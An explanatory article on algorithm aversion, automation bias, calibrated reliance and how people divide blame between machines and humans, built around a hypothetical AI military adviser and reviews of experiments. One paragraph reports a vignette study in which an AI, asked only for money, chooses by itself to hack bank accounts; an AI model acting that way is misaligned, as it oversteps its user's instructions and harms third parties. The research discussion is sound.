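# Algorithm aversion and unequal blame for machine and human errors

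## What algorithm aversion and unequal blame mean

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than on a human whose judgement is no better. Here, "algorithm" and "machine" both mean any formula, statistical model or AI system that produces a forecast, a recommendation or a decision. Scholars noted in the 1950s that experts disliked such tools, but no one tested this dislike in experiments until decades later, and the term "algorithm aversion" dates only from the 2010s. Researchers in a related field study whether people blame a machine more or less than a human for the same error. Both subjects are relevant whenever a person makes the final decision after receiving a machine's advice.

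Suppose that over the past year, an AI adviser's recommendations to a commander have worked out better than those of the commander's own staff. That makes it an AI strategist, meaning a system that recommends military or political strategy and has a better record than the human advisers. Last week it recommended a river crossing at a point that it wrongly rated as undefended, and the unit that crossed there came under fire and lost vehicles. This morning it recommends another crossing, but the staff would rather wait.

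The commander may now lose confidence in the adviser or choose the staff's plan over the adviser's, and people may blame somebody for last week's losses. Each of these can happen without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Confidence is a belief about how good an adviser is. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that named the phenomenon, illustrates a loss of confidence with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Drivers who made that mistake themselves would mostly dismiss it, but many would hesitate to use a GPS again if it had made the same mistake. How much one error should lower confidence depends on the adviser's previous record. If 40 of an adviser's 50 recommendations were good, one more failure lowers its success rate from 80 to about 78 percent.

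Choosing whether to follow advice is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which an observer can see in what people do. A commander may trust a machine adviser less than last month and still follow it because the staff's record is worse. An override is a decision by the responsible human to reject the machine's recommendation and do something else. A commander may override the adviser even while thinking it is probably right.

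Blame comes afterwards, and mostly from other people: superiors, legislators, the press, the families of the dead.

### Who can be blamed

Four parties could be blamed in the river case. The machine made the recommendation, and the commander, as its user, acted on it. The company that built the system may have tested it poorly or promised too much. The institution, here the armed force, bought the system and wrote the rules for its use.

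Many people put fault on the machine itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and read short accounts of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants assigned percentages of the fault to the victim, the organisation that deployed the system, the user and the system. About 36 percent assigned part of it to the system. American law does not allow this, since an AI system is not a legal person and cannot compensate anyone, so the researchers told the participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

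The AI's share of the blame often did not pass to the deployer alone. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues link this "blame leakage" to the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the excessive responsibility that falls on the human operator closest to a failure. The accounts concerned civil claims for compensation, so they offer only a hint of how the public would treat an officer, but they suggest that a commander, as the person closest to the machine, could take some of its blame.

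The division of blame also depends on how much the machine decided by itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and to rate the blame of the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, it was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation falls somewhere between these cases, because the machine picked the means and a human accepted them before anything happened.

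These results describe how people divide blame within a single event. Blame asymmetry, by contrast, is a difference in how much blame people assign for the same error depending on whether a machine or a human made it. Either one may be blamed more, and measuring the difference requires two versions of one event. Carro and Lagnado made this comparison by swapping the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had performed the same action.

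### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

The human in the definition of algorithm aversion may be oneself or somebody else. The distinction matters because, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, people discount nearly all advice. They typically move 30 to 35 percent of the way from their first estimate towards another person's, although moving 50 percent, which averages the two, would usually make them more accurate. A commander who ignores the machine but would ignore a colleague just as readily is overconfident rather than distrustful of machines, though both failings produce the same override.

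To separate the two, Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were given an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it, against 30 percent for those who believed it came from other people. Giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst and colleagues as proof of a general dislike of machines, when those experiments were about what people do after watching a machine err.

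Automation bias goes beyond appreciation to harmful overreliance, in which a person relies on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, for example by following wrong advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a faulty recommendation without checking it against other sources, as when an officer orders a strike on a wrongly identified target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer misses an approaching column that the system didn't flag.

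### Right and wrong advice, followed and overridden

Advice is right or wrong, and the commander follows it or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Commander follows | Commander overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance: the commander gains from the machine's accuracy | Under-reliance: the commander loses good advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the commander adopts the machine's error | Correct override: the commander escapes the machine's error |

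The table alone doesn't show why the commander acted. A commander who follows correct advice to cross the river may have planned to cross anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore includes the person's initial decision in its definitions, and counts reliance on correct advice only when someone starts out wrong and switches. A commander who rejects wrong advice may still make a bad choice if there are more than two options.

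The same people can also both miss good advice and follow bad advice. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams with AI helpers missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Algorithm aversion and automation bias therefore describe patterns over many decisions, and overriding one recommendation that later proves right does not establish aversion.

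Calibrated reliance is the standard against which such patterns count as mistakes: following a machine as often, and in the cases, that its accuracy justifies. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the idea a mathematical form. They look only at cases in which human and machine disagree, since agreement leaves nothing to choose, and define the level of reliance as

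γ = Pr(a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>),

the probability that the final action *a* matches the machine's recommendation y<sup>AI</sup>, given that the human's own recommendation y<sup>H</sup> is different. The appropriate level is the one that a perfectly rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. Anyone below it under-relies, and anyone above it over-relies.

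The definition has two parts, how often to follow the adviser and in which cases, and a commander can get one wrong without the other. Suppose the commander and the adviser disagree on ten yes-or-no questions and the adviser is right on seven. If nothing distinguishes those seven beforehand, the best policy is to follow the adviser every time and be right seven times. A commander who follows the adviser in only seven cases because it is right 70 percent of the time, and overrides the other three at random, can expect to be right only 5.8 times (4.9 from the cases followed and 0.9 from the rest). Guo and colleagues call the loss from following an adviser too seldom or too often reliance loss.

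If a careful reader of the reports could tell the three bad recommendations from the good ones, the ideal commander would override exactly those three and be right all ten times. Another commander who also overrides three, but picks three of the good ones, is right only four times. Guo and colleagues call the loss from overriding the right number of recommendations but choosing the wrong ones discrimination loss. They measure both losses by the value of the decisions, so a needless override counts for less when the choice was close than when following the adviser was much the better choice.

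This is also why they object to grading people by hindsight, as the four-outcome table does. The commander who followed the adviser all ten times, with no way to tell the cases apart, used the best policy available, yet the table counts three cases of over-reliance. Guo and colleagues describe the same puzzle in published experiments. Teams of humans and AI often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the humans relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who count mistakes by outcome find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice. An investigator reviewing a single failed crossing is in much the same position as those researchers, and sees only a commander who followed a machine's wrong recommendation.

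### Why a preference for humans counts as a bias

Preferring human judgement is an error only if the human judges no better than the machine. Evidence that this is often the case predates computers. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace it to a 1928 study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 paroled offenders in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each offender's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided.

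In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In "clinical" prediction an expert weighs the facts in their head or by discussing them with colleagues, while in "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction a fixed rule combines them. After Grove and Meehl corrected one study that the book had counted in the clinicians' favor, the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study. Many of the formulas were crude, and in several studies the experts had extra information.

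The largest test of Meehl's conclusion is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), in which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who summarised the same studies, counted one side as clearly better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct predictions. By that measure, the mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. Under other methods of analysis, the share of studies in which the mechanical method was clearly better falls from 47 percent to 33 percent.

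The machine usually won or drew, and it drew often enough that its lead should not be overstated. But the comparisons favoured the humans. Grove and Meehl report that in most of the studies the clinicians had all of the formula's data and more, and that the formula never had more data than the clinicians. Experience and training made little or no difference to how well the experts did against the formula. The clinicians' 8 wins had no obvious feature in common, so they do not point to a field in which expert judgement is reliably better.

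Some practitioners reply that they use both methods and need not choose, but Grove and Meehl argue that they must choose when the methods disagree. In their example, a dental school's equation predicts that an applicant will do well, while the dean's committee predicts the opposite. The school can consult both, but it must either admit or reject the applicant. The commander at the river also has to choose.

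The commander cannot apply the 10 percent figure to war plans. Grove and colleagues included only studies that predicted health or human behaviour, such as medical and psychiatric diagnosis, the outcome of treatment, success in training or work, violence, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. The military studies predicted how well individuals would adjust to service, and none of the studies covered war plans. Parole boards and clinics see thousands of similar cases with outcomes that someone can later check, whereas a campaign may have no close precedent and faces an opponent who reacts to the plan. The case for following an adviser that has outperformed the staff for a year therefore has to rest on the adviser's own record.

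Whether rejecting the better machine this morning is a mistake therefore depends on more than its average performance. It also depends, for instance, on whether the commander has private information, meaning relevant facts that the machine lacks. Blame may also push people towards rejection whatever the facts are. A commander who expects more punishment for a failure on the machine's advice than for one on the staff's has a reason to wait at the river even while believing that the machine is right. Waiting for that reason would be a defensive decision, in which the decider chooses the option that is safest for their reputation over the one they think best.

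## When it is reasonable to reject a more accurate adviser

It is reasonable to reject a more accurate adviser when a person has grounds, before anyone knows the outcome, to expect that another option will better serve the aims the decision should serve in that particular case. A commander who waits at the river may meet this standard if the purpose is to protect the unit, but not if it is to protect their own career.

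Last week's error may have shown that the adviser is worse than its record suggested, and worse than the staff. Or the adviser may be as good as before, but something about this morning's crossing makes it an exception.

### Learning from an error

A person can use the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), to calculate how far an error should lower their opinion of an adviser. It describes what someone who started with no opinion should believe about the adviser's success rate after *a* successes and *b* failures. The expected accuracy is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each further failure adds 1 to *b*.

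| Adviser | Record | Expected accuracy | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with a short record | Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 9/11 = 82% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Human adviser | Beta(80, 20) | 80% | 80/101 = 79% | 80/102 = 78% |
| Machine with a long record | Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 900/1001 = 89.9% | 900/1002 = 89.8% |

Someone who has watched the first machine err twice should expect more from the human, even if the human has made the same two errors. This switch involves no prejudice against machines. The third machine started with the same expected accuracy as the first, but it would have to fail 126 times in a row before the human looked better. So if two people each drop a machine after two errors, an observer can't tell whether either was unreasonable without knowing what record each had seen.

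Someone with many decisions ahead has more to consider than expected accuracy. After its two errors, the first machine still has about a 38 percent chance of having a true success rate above 80 percent, and the only way to find out may be to keep using it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option by trying it.

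Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*, applied the idea to advice from an AI. In their experiment, 40 people judged 240 times whether a cloud of dots was moving mostly left or right, and could ask an AI for advice after each first answer. They could find out how accurate the AI was only by asking. The AI was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the participants' first answers, so asking would have helped most people, yet some stopped asking after a few trials.

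The researchers then simulated people who update beta distributions representing their beliefs about their own accuracy and the AI's. Each simulated person asks for advice when an optimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, minus a small penalty for time and effort, exceeds the same kind of estimate of their own accuracy. Everyone started with Beta(7, 4) for themselves, which has a mean of 64 percent, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) for the AI, meaning they had almost no opinion of it. One simulated person asked on the first trial, received wrong advice and never asked again, while others kept asking. Since they all began with identical beliefs and no dislike of AI, the difference came from chance variation in the feedback.

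Kumar and colleagues conclude that nearly optimal learning can produce algorithm aversion, but their result depends heavily on the blank starting opinion. Starting from Beta(0.1, 0.1), a single failure lowers the AI's expected accuracy from 50 percent to 8 percent. A person who first assumed that the AI was about as good as themselves, at Beta(7, 4), would lower their estimate only to 58 percent. The model is therefore a much better defence of people who have bad luck early on with an unfamiliar machine than of a commander who has a year of results to look at.

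Even long use of a machine may not show a supervisor whether its judgement is better than their own. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a supervisor who can check whether the machine was right only after deciding to act. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether there was a tumour, but one who overrules the machine and sends the patient home may not. Under some conditions, the supervisor never learns whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it. The supervisor can also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, ESMT Berlin, notes that systematic overriding need not come from aversion. A commander who waits at the river has the same problem as the doctor who sends the patient home, unless a patrol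 later checks whether the far bank was defended.

### Which recommendations to override

Now suppose that the commander does not doubt the machine's average accuracy. Its plan would have worked in 900 of 1,000 decisions, and the human overrides it in 100 of the 1,000.

If the machine's plan would have worked in 85 of those 100 cases and the human's plan works in 60, the total falls from 900 to 875, and accuracy from 90 to 87.5 percent. If the machine's plan would have worked in only 50 of them and the human's works in 70, accuracy rises to 92 percent. In general,

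change in accuracy = *o* × (*h* − *m*),

where *o* is the share of decisions that the human overrides, *h* is the human's success rate in those cases and *m* is the machine's success rate in the same cases. Neither side's overall average appears in the formula. In the second example, the human succeeds 70 percent of the time, well short of the machine's usual 90, and still improves the result because these are cases in which the machine does badly. A human who overrides at random gets no such help, because the machine will be right in 90 percent of the overridden cases too.

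Overriding the machine is harder to justify on yes-or-no questions. Two different plans can both work, but a yes-or-no question has only one right answer, so when the human and the machine disagree, *h* = 1 − *m*. An override then helps only where the machine is wrong more than half the time. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time overall, the human has to find a group of cases in which it is usually wrong.

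The machine's better average therefore does not settle the single case, but the human has to be able to tell which cases are exceptions. One old argument would remove this requirement by denying that averages apply to individuals at all. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht (2025) quotes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, objected in 1942 to the inference that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of such delinquents do. Allport held that the individual is certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to a similar complaint in medicine that if every patient is unique, the doctor's past patients are no guide either. Likewise, an officer who rejects a machine because no two battles are alike would have the same reason to ignore the staff.

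Meehl, who reviewed the early comparisons of experts with formulas, imagined a table showing that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. Anyone who knows that Glotz has a broken leg this Friday should disregard that figure. Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, and asked that someone count how often their predictions come true. Recht argues that statistical rules win this kind of test almost by definition, because if the future resembles the past and the judge looks only at average scores, the best method is whichever rule had the best average in the past.

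That is a fair warning about what the comparisons measure. Recht adds that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and thought expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. But scoring by averages still allows exceptions, as long as they improve the results in total, which is what *h* − *m* measures. A person who has found real broken legs will have a good record on overrides.

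*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) examines how much the human needs to know about the exceptions. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and advisers who are individually calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Any method of combining such advisers that is guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate of them must essentially always follow the same adviser, except when another is fully certain. Professor Glotz's broken leg comes close to providing that certainty. Without it, the human must know which adviser tends to be right when they disagree, as well as how reliable each one is. Selective overriding may still succeed without this knowledge, but it is not guaranteed to avoid a result worse than either adviser's. The theorem applies when performance is measured by the number of correct answers.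 If it is measured by the squared error of a probability, simply averaging the advisers' probabilities is guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate adviser.

### What can justify an override

It can be reasonable to reject a more accurate machine's advice when a person has information the machine lacks, when conditions differ from those in its record, when the machine was built for different goals, or when some errors are much more serious than others.

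Private information is the most familiar reason to reject a more accurate adviser. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* states the rule that statistical predictions are at least as reliable as those of experts, provided that both use the same evidence. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists among the causes of aversion the belief that certain experts have unique knowledge. This belief justifies overriding the machine only if the machine really lacks that knowledge.

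Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100 and treatment makes sense only if the patient is more likely than not to have it. A machine finds a pattern in the laboratory results that is 20 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. That raises the probability to 17 percent, so the machine recommends against treatment. The doctor then notices a symptom at the bedside that is also 20 times as common in sick patients. If the symptom is independent of the laboratory pattern, the two together raise the probability to 80 percent, and the doctor should override the recommendation. But if the machine already used the symptom to reach 17 percent, the probability is still 17 percent, and a doctor who raises it to 80 has counted the symptom twice.

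Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect and model it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the value of the AI's advice to a particular human as the value of both sets of information together minus the value of what the human already knows. The advice never hurts a perfectly rational person, but it can hurt someone who neglects correlation, and the loss grows with the overlap between what the human and the machine know. Even an imperfect human gains from the advice when the overlap is small, but when it is large, either the human or the machine should decide alone, depending on how good the machine is.

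To justify an override of this kind, a person therefore needs to name a specific fact, give a reason to think the machine did not have it, and estimate how far it shifts the odds. A general sense of knowing more is weak support. The clinicians in Grove and Meehl's studies usually had more data than the formula but seldom made more accurate predictions. Lowens's *Accuracy Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Yeomans and colleagues in which an algorithm predicted how funny people would find a set of jokes better than their close friends and relatives did.

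A machine's record is evidence only about cases like those in the record. Suppose a system has succeeded in 900 of 1,000 summer operations and 4 of 10 winter ones. For a decision in January, Beta(4, 6) is closer to the relevant distribution than Beta(904, 106), which pools both seasons. Someone who overrides the machine has to name the relevant difference and explain why it should affect accuracy. Conditions have almost always changed in some way, so that alone can't justify an override. The best evidence is how the machine did in similar cases, if there are any. The human's experience may come from summer too, so the person also needs some reason to think the change harms human judgement less than the machine's.

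A machine can also be right about a question that is only part of the decision. Lowens told survey participants about an algorithm that was much better than judges at predicting whether a criminal defendant would fail to appear for trial, and asked who should decide which defendants to release. Many who preferred judges were wary of what Lowens calls a task mismatch, meaning that the judge's job involves more than the prediction. Someone who overrides the machine on these grounds should be able to say what part of the job the machine leaves out, and show that the alternative handles that part well enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

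A commander can accept a machine's forecast and still reasonably reject its recommendation if one kind of error would do more harm than the other. Suppose the machine estimates a 90 percent chance that the far bank is undefended, and a successful crossing would save one day. If an ambush would set the unit back by the equivalent of ten days, crossing loses a tenth of a day on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1), and the commander should wait. If the setback were eight days, the commander should cross. This reasoning fails if the machine has already weighed the same losses, or if the commander ignores the losses from waiting. The best evidence that a commander is reasoning this way is a set of estimated losses written down beforehand and applied in every case, including those where they favour the machine's recommendation. These estimates should not include harm to the commander's own reputation.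 *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who overrides a better algorithm because relying on it would suggest low ability, which is rational for the worker but bad for the employer.

### Whether aversion is a bias

Several scholars object that researchers use words such as "bias" too freely. Sunstein and Gaffe write that preferring a human appears to be a mistake when the algorithm is known to be better, appears to be correct when people are better, and may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is better. They write "appears" even in the first case because there may be a good reason to favour a human judge in a particular situation. Lowens argues that policymakers should treat public outcry against an algorithm as possible evidence of a task mismatch. People who deal with an immigration office or a benefits system may know things about it that its designers don't.

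Participants in the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion lacked the usual good reasons to reject a more accurate adviser. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people used application data to forecast how well business students had done. The statistical model used the same kinds of data, so participants had no private information. The students in the paid round came from the same pool as those in the practice round, so conditions had not changed. Participants earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, which fixed both the goal and the cost of an error. They also had to choose one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts, so they could not pick out exceptions. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Lowens concedes that choosing the human under these conditions is irrational, and objects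 only to extending that conclusion to settings where humans do more than predict.

It is harder to design an experiment that rules out learning from errors. In one of the studies, people who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 American states exactly right by number of airline passengers, but it got only 6 right. Anyone who expected 30 and then saw the model's results was right to lose confidence in it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments, found that participants abandoned an AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, but not when they learned that it and the human forecaster had made equally large errors. The researchers describe this as quite rational updating. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, which draws on 221,000 decisions by patients about insulin doses, even reports that people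 reacted less harshly to algorithmic errors than to human ones.

Lower expectations can't explain everything in the airline study, however. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to get about 16 states exactly right and themselves about 9. Among participants who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63 percent bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent if they had. So a large minority bet against the forecaster they rated higher, and seeing it err made them more likely to do so. Near misses also paid something, so expecting more perfect predictions is not quite the same as expecting higher earnings, but the gap between belief and choice is hard to explain by learning.

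In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) calls aversion belief-based if people think the algorithm is less able, and preference-based if they dislike choosing it whatever its ability. Judging whether the belief is mistaken requires evidence about the machine's performance. The dislike can lead people to choose the worse adviser even when their beliefs are accurate. In Antoniou's experiment, people evaluated answers to economic questions, and their evaluations showed no sign of aversion.

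People can also prefer a less accurate human forecaster without disliking machines. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people feel the first unit of forecasting error more than the fifth, and the fifth more than the fifteenth, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth. They therefore favour a forecaster with a better chance of being almost perfect, even at a higher risk of being far off. Human forecasters seem to offer that chance, and participants turned to their own predictions more often as the task became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. The preference makes sense when a forecast that is slightly off is as useless as one that is far off. It makes much less sense for a manager ordering stock, for whom every unit of error costs money.

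## Experiments in which people watch an algorithm make mistakes

The idea that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err goes back to five studies that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Earlier scholars had suggested that people dislike formulas because they hold out for a perfect forecast, or because they believe a formula cannot learn or take account of an individual, but almost all the evidence for these explanations was anecdotal. Dietvorst and colleagues had some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing between the model and a human, and compared their choices with those of people who had not watched.

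### The five original studies

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of an MBA admissions officer. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and forecast the percentile in which that person had finished among classmates. The researchers' model also forecast these percentiles.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made no forecasts but saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. The "model-and-human" group made forecasts and also saw the model's. The control group made no practice forecasts and saw no forecasts or results. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

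The other studies changed parts of this design. The errors in the table come from the paid forecasts.

| Study | People | Task | Human alternative to the model | Model's average error | Humans' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Success of MBA students | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Success of MBA students | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
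| 3a | 410 | Rank of US states by airline passengers | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Rank of US states by airline passengers | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | Success of MBA students | Another participant | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. In the MBA task, its forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the true results (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), against .16 for the human forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for people. Including practice rounds, human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task.

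In Study 2, everyone saw both the model and the human make forecasts, while the other four studies compared groups. In all four, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Watching the human make forecasts did not significantly change how often people bet on the human. Even the people who saw both forecasters, most of whom (610 of 741) had seen the model outperform the human, were among the least likely to bet on the model.

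The evidence is weaker for the people who saw the model win. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at them, the drop was still statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = .111), which had only about 100 people per group. The researchers repeated Study 3a with about 250 people per group, as Study 3b, because similar studies they had run earlier had given weaker results. This time the p-value was .002. The effect therefore seems to exist in the airline task too, but it was clearly smaller than in the MBA task, perhaps because the model's lead was much larger in the airline task.

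In Study 4 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and those who had watched the model were still less likely to choose it. Pride in one's own judgement therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It probably plays a part, since people in Study 4 were more willing to bet on the model than people in Study 1, who had to bet against themselves to do so. In Study 2, people who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than people with harder targets. They were equally confident in the model but more confident in themselves (3.2 against 2.7 on a five-point scale).

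### How confidence changed

Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that compared groups. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had watched only the model. Watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

Dietvorst and colleagues interpret this as greater tolerance for human error than for machine error. But in the three studies where confidence in the human held up, participants were rating themselves, and Study 4 was the only one in which they rated someone else. The results could therefore also mean that people forgive their own errors but learn from those of other people and machines. This would not fully explain the difference between machine and human, because in Study 4 confidence in the model still fell more than confidence in the other person did.

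People who had seen no forecasts trusted the model more than the human, while those who had watched the model forecast trusted the two about equally. Yet most people in the second group bet on the human. Among people who gave the two forecasters the same confidence rating, a majority chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. People needed to have clearly more confidence in the model to choose it, so a modest loss of confidence was enough to change their bets.

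Part of that reluctance may come from what people think a model cannot do. Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They saw no evidence for the second belief, because the model stayed the same throughout.

Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that watching errors does not explain all the aversion they found. Some people kept using the model after seeing it err, and others rejected it without seeing it perform. They also did not test a model many times more accurate than the people it was compared with.

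### People who have seen no errors

Logg and colleagues gave the airline task to 403 people and showed them no past forecasts. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88 percent bet on the model, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the model and themselves. Confidence in the model was the same in both groups, and the gap arose because people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's.

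These results are compatible with those of the original 2015 studies. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in those studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start out willing to rely on an algorithm and to become less willing when they watch it work.

The other experiments by Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice, using

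weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 percent. People preferred an algorithm's advice when guessing how much a man weighed, and also in tasks that depend more on taste. When 215 people forecast the positions of songs in the American pop chart, they gave identical advice a weight of 37 percent if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 21 percent if it was labeled as coming from other people. When 286 people predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 38 percent for the algorithm and 26 percent for other people. Both labels were truthful, since the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses.

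Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a scholarly society for the study of judgement, and offered a prize for accurately predicting the results. On average, the researchers expected participants to give advice from people 14 points more weight than advice from an algorithm, but participants gave it about 12 points less.

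People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 earlier participants, while the human advice came from one participant picked at random. People would have done best by giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 100 percent and the person's 50 percent. They actually gave the algorithm's advice 34 percent and the person's 24 percent.

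Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online, who may not be representative of commanders or ministers. Logg and colleagues therefore also recruited 70 professionals in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors. They and 301 members of the public answered the same four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017 and whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

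Members of the public who received the algorithm's advice made more accurate forecasts than professionals who received it. This comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice on the cyber question was badly wrong. It gave the event a 12 percent chance, and the event happened days before the deadline. The professionals' refusal to take advice is better established. It seems to reflect overconfidence more than dislike of machines, since they treated human advisers in much the same way.

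### What one piece of bad advice does

Participants in the labelling experiments never learned whether the advice was good. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in a paper also titled *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, gave people advice on forecasts, some of it bad. They found no general preference for human advisers, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with either.

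In *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) tested how people respond when one adviser replaces another. Participants made ten forecasts with a human or automated adviser, rated it, and made ten more with a new adviser of the same type or the other type. At first, they used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another machine. After bad advice, they used it less if it had replaced a human, and rated its advice as lower in quality. Human advisers who replaced machines got better ratings.

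Prahl's explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and humans to be fallible, and they are more aware of this difference when they have just dealt with a human. If the pattern carries over to the military, a commander whose AI strategist has just replaced a trusted human planner might follow its advice eagerly at first, then react more sharply to its first failure than someone who has only worked with machines.

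Lin's insulin study and the experiments on error size in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion: When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?*, a different paper with the same main title, are exceptions to this harsher reaction. In the error-size experiments, aversion disappeared as the AI's past error became smaller or the human's became larger. People could even keep supporting an AI that did worse than they had expected, as long as they expected a human to do worse still.

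The experiments differ in what people learned and in what they had to decide.

| Experiments | What people learned about accuracy | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Results of 10 or 15 forecasts, one at a time | Which forecaster to bet on, all or nothing |
| Logg and colleagues | Nothing | How far to move towards advice, or which forecaster to bet on |
| Prahl and Van Swol | Some of the advice they received was bad | How much to use the next advice |
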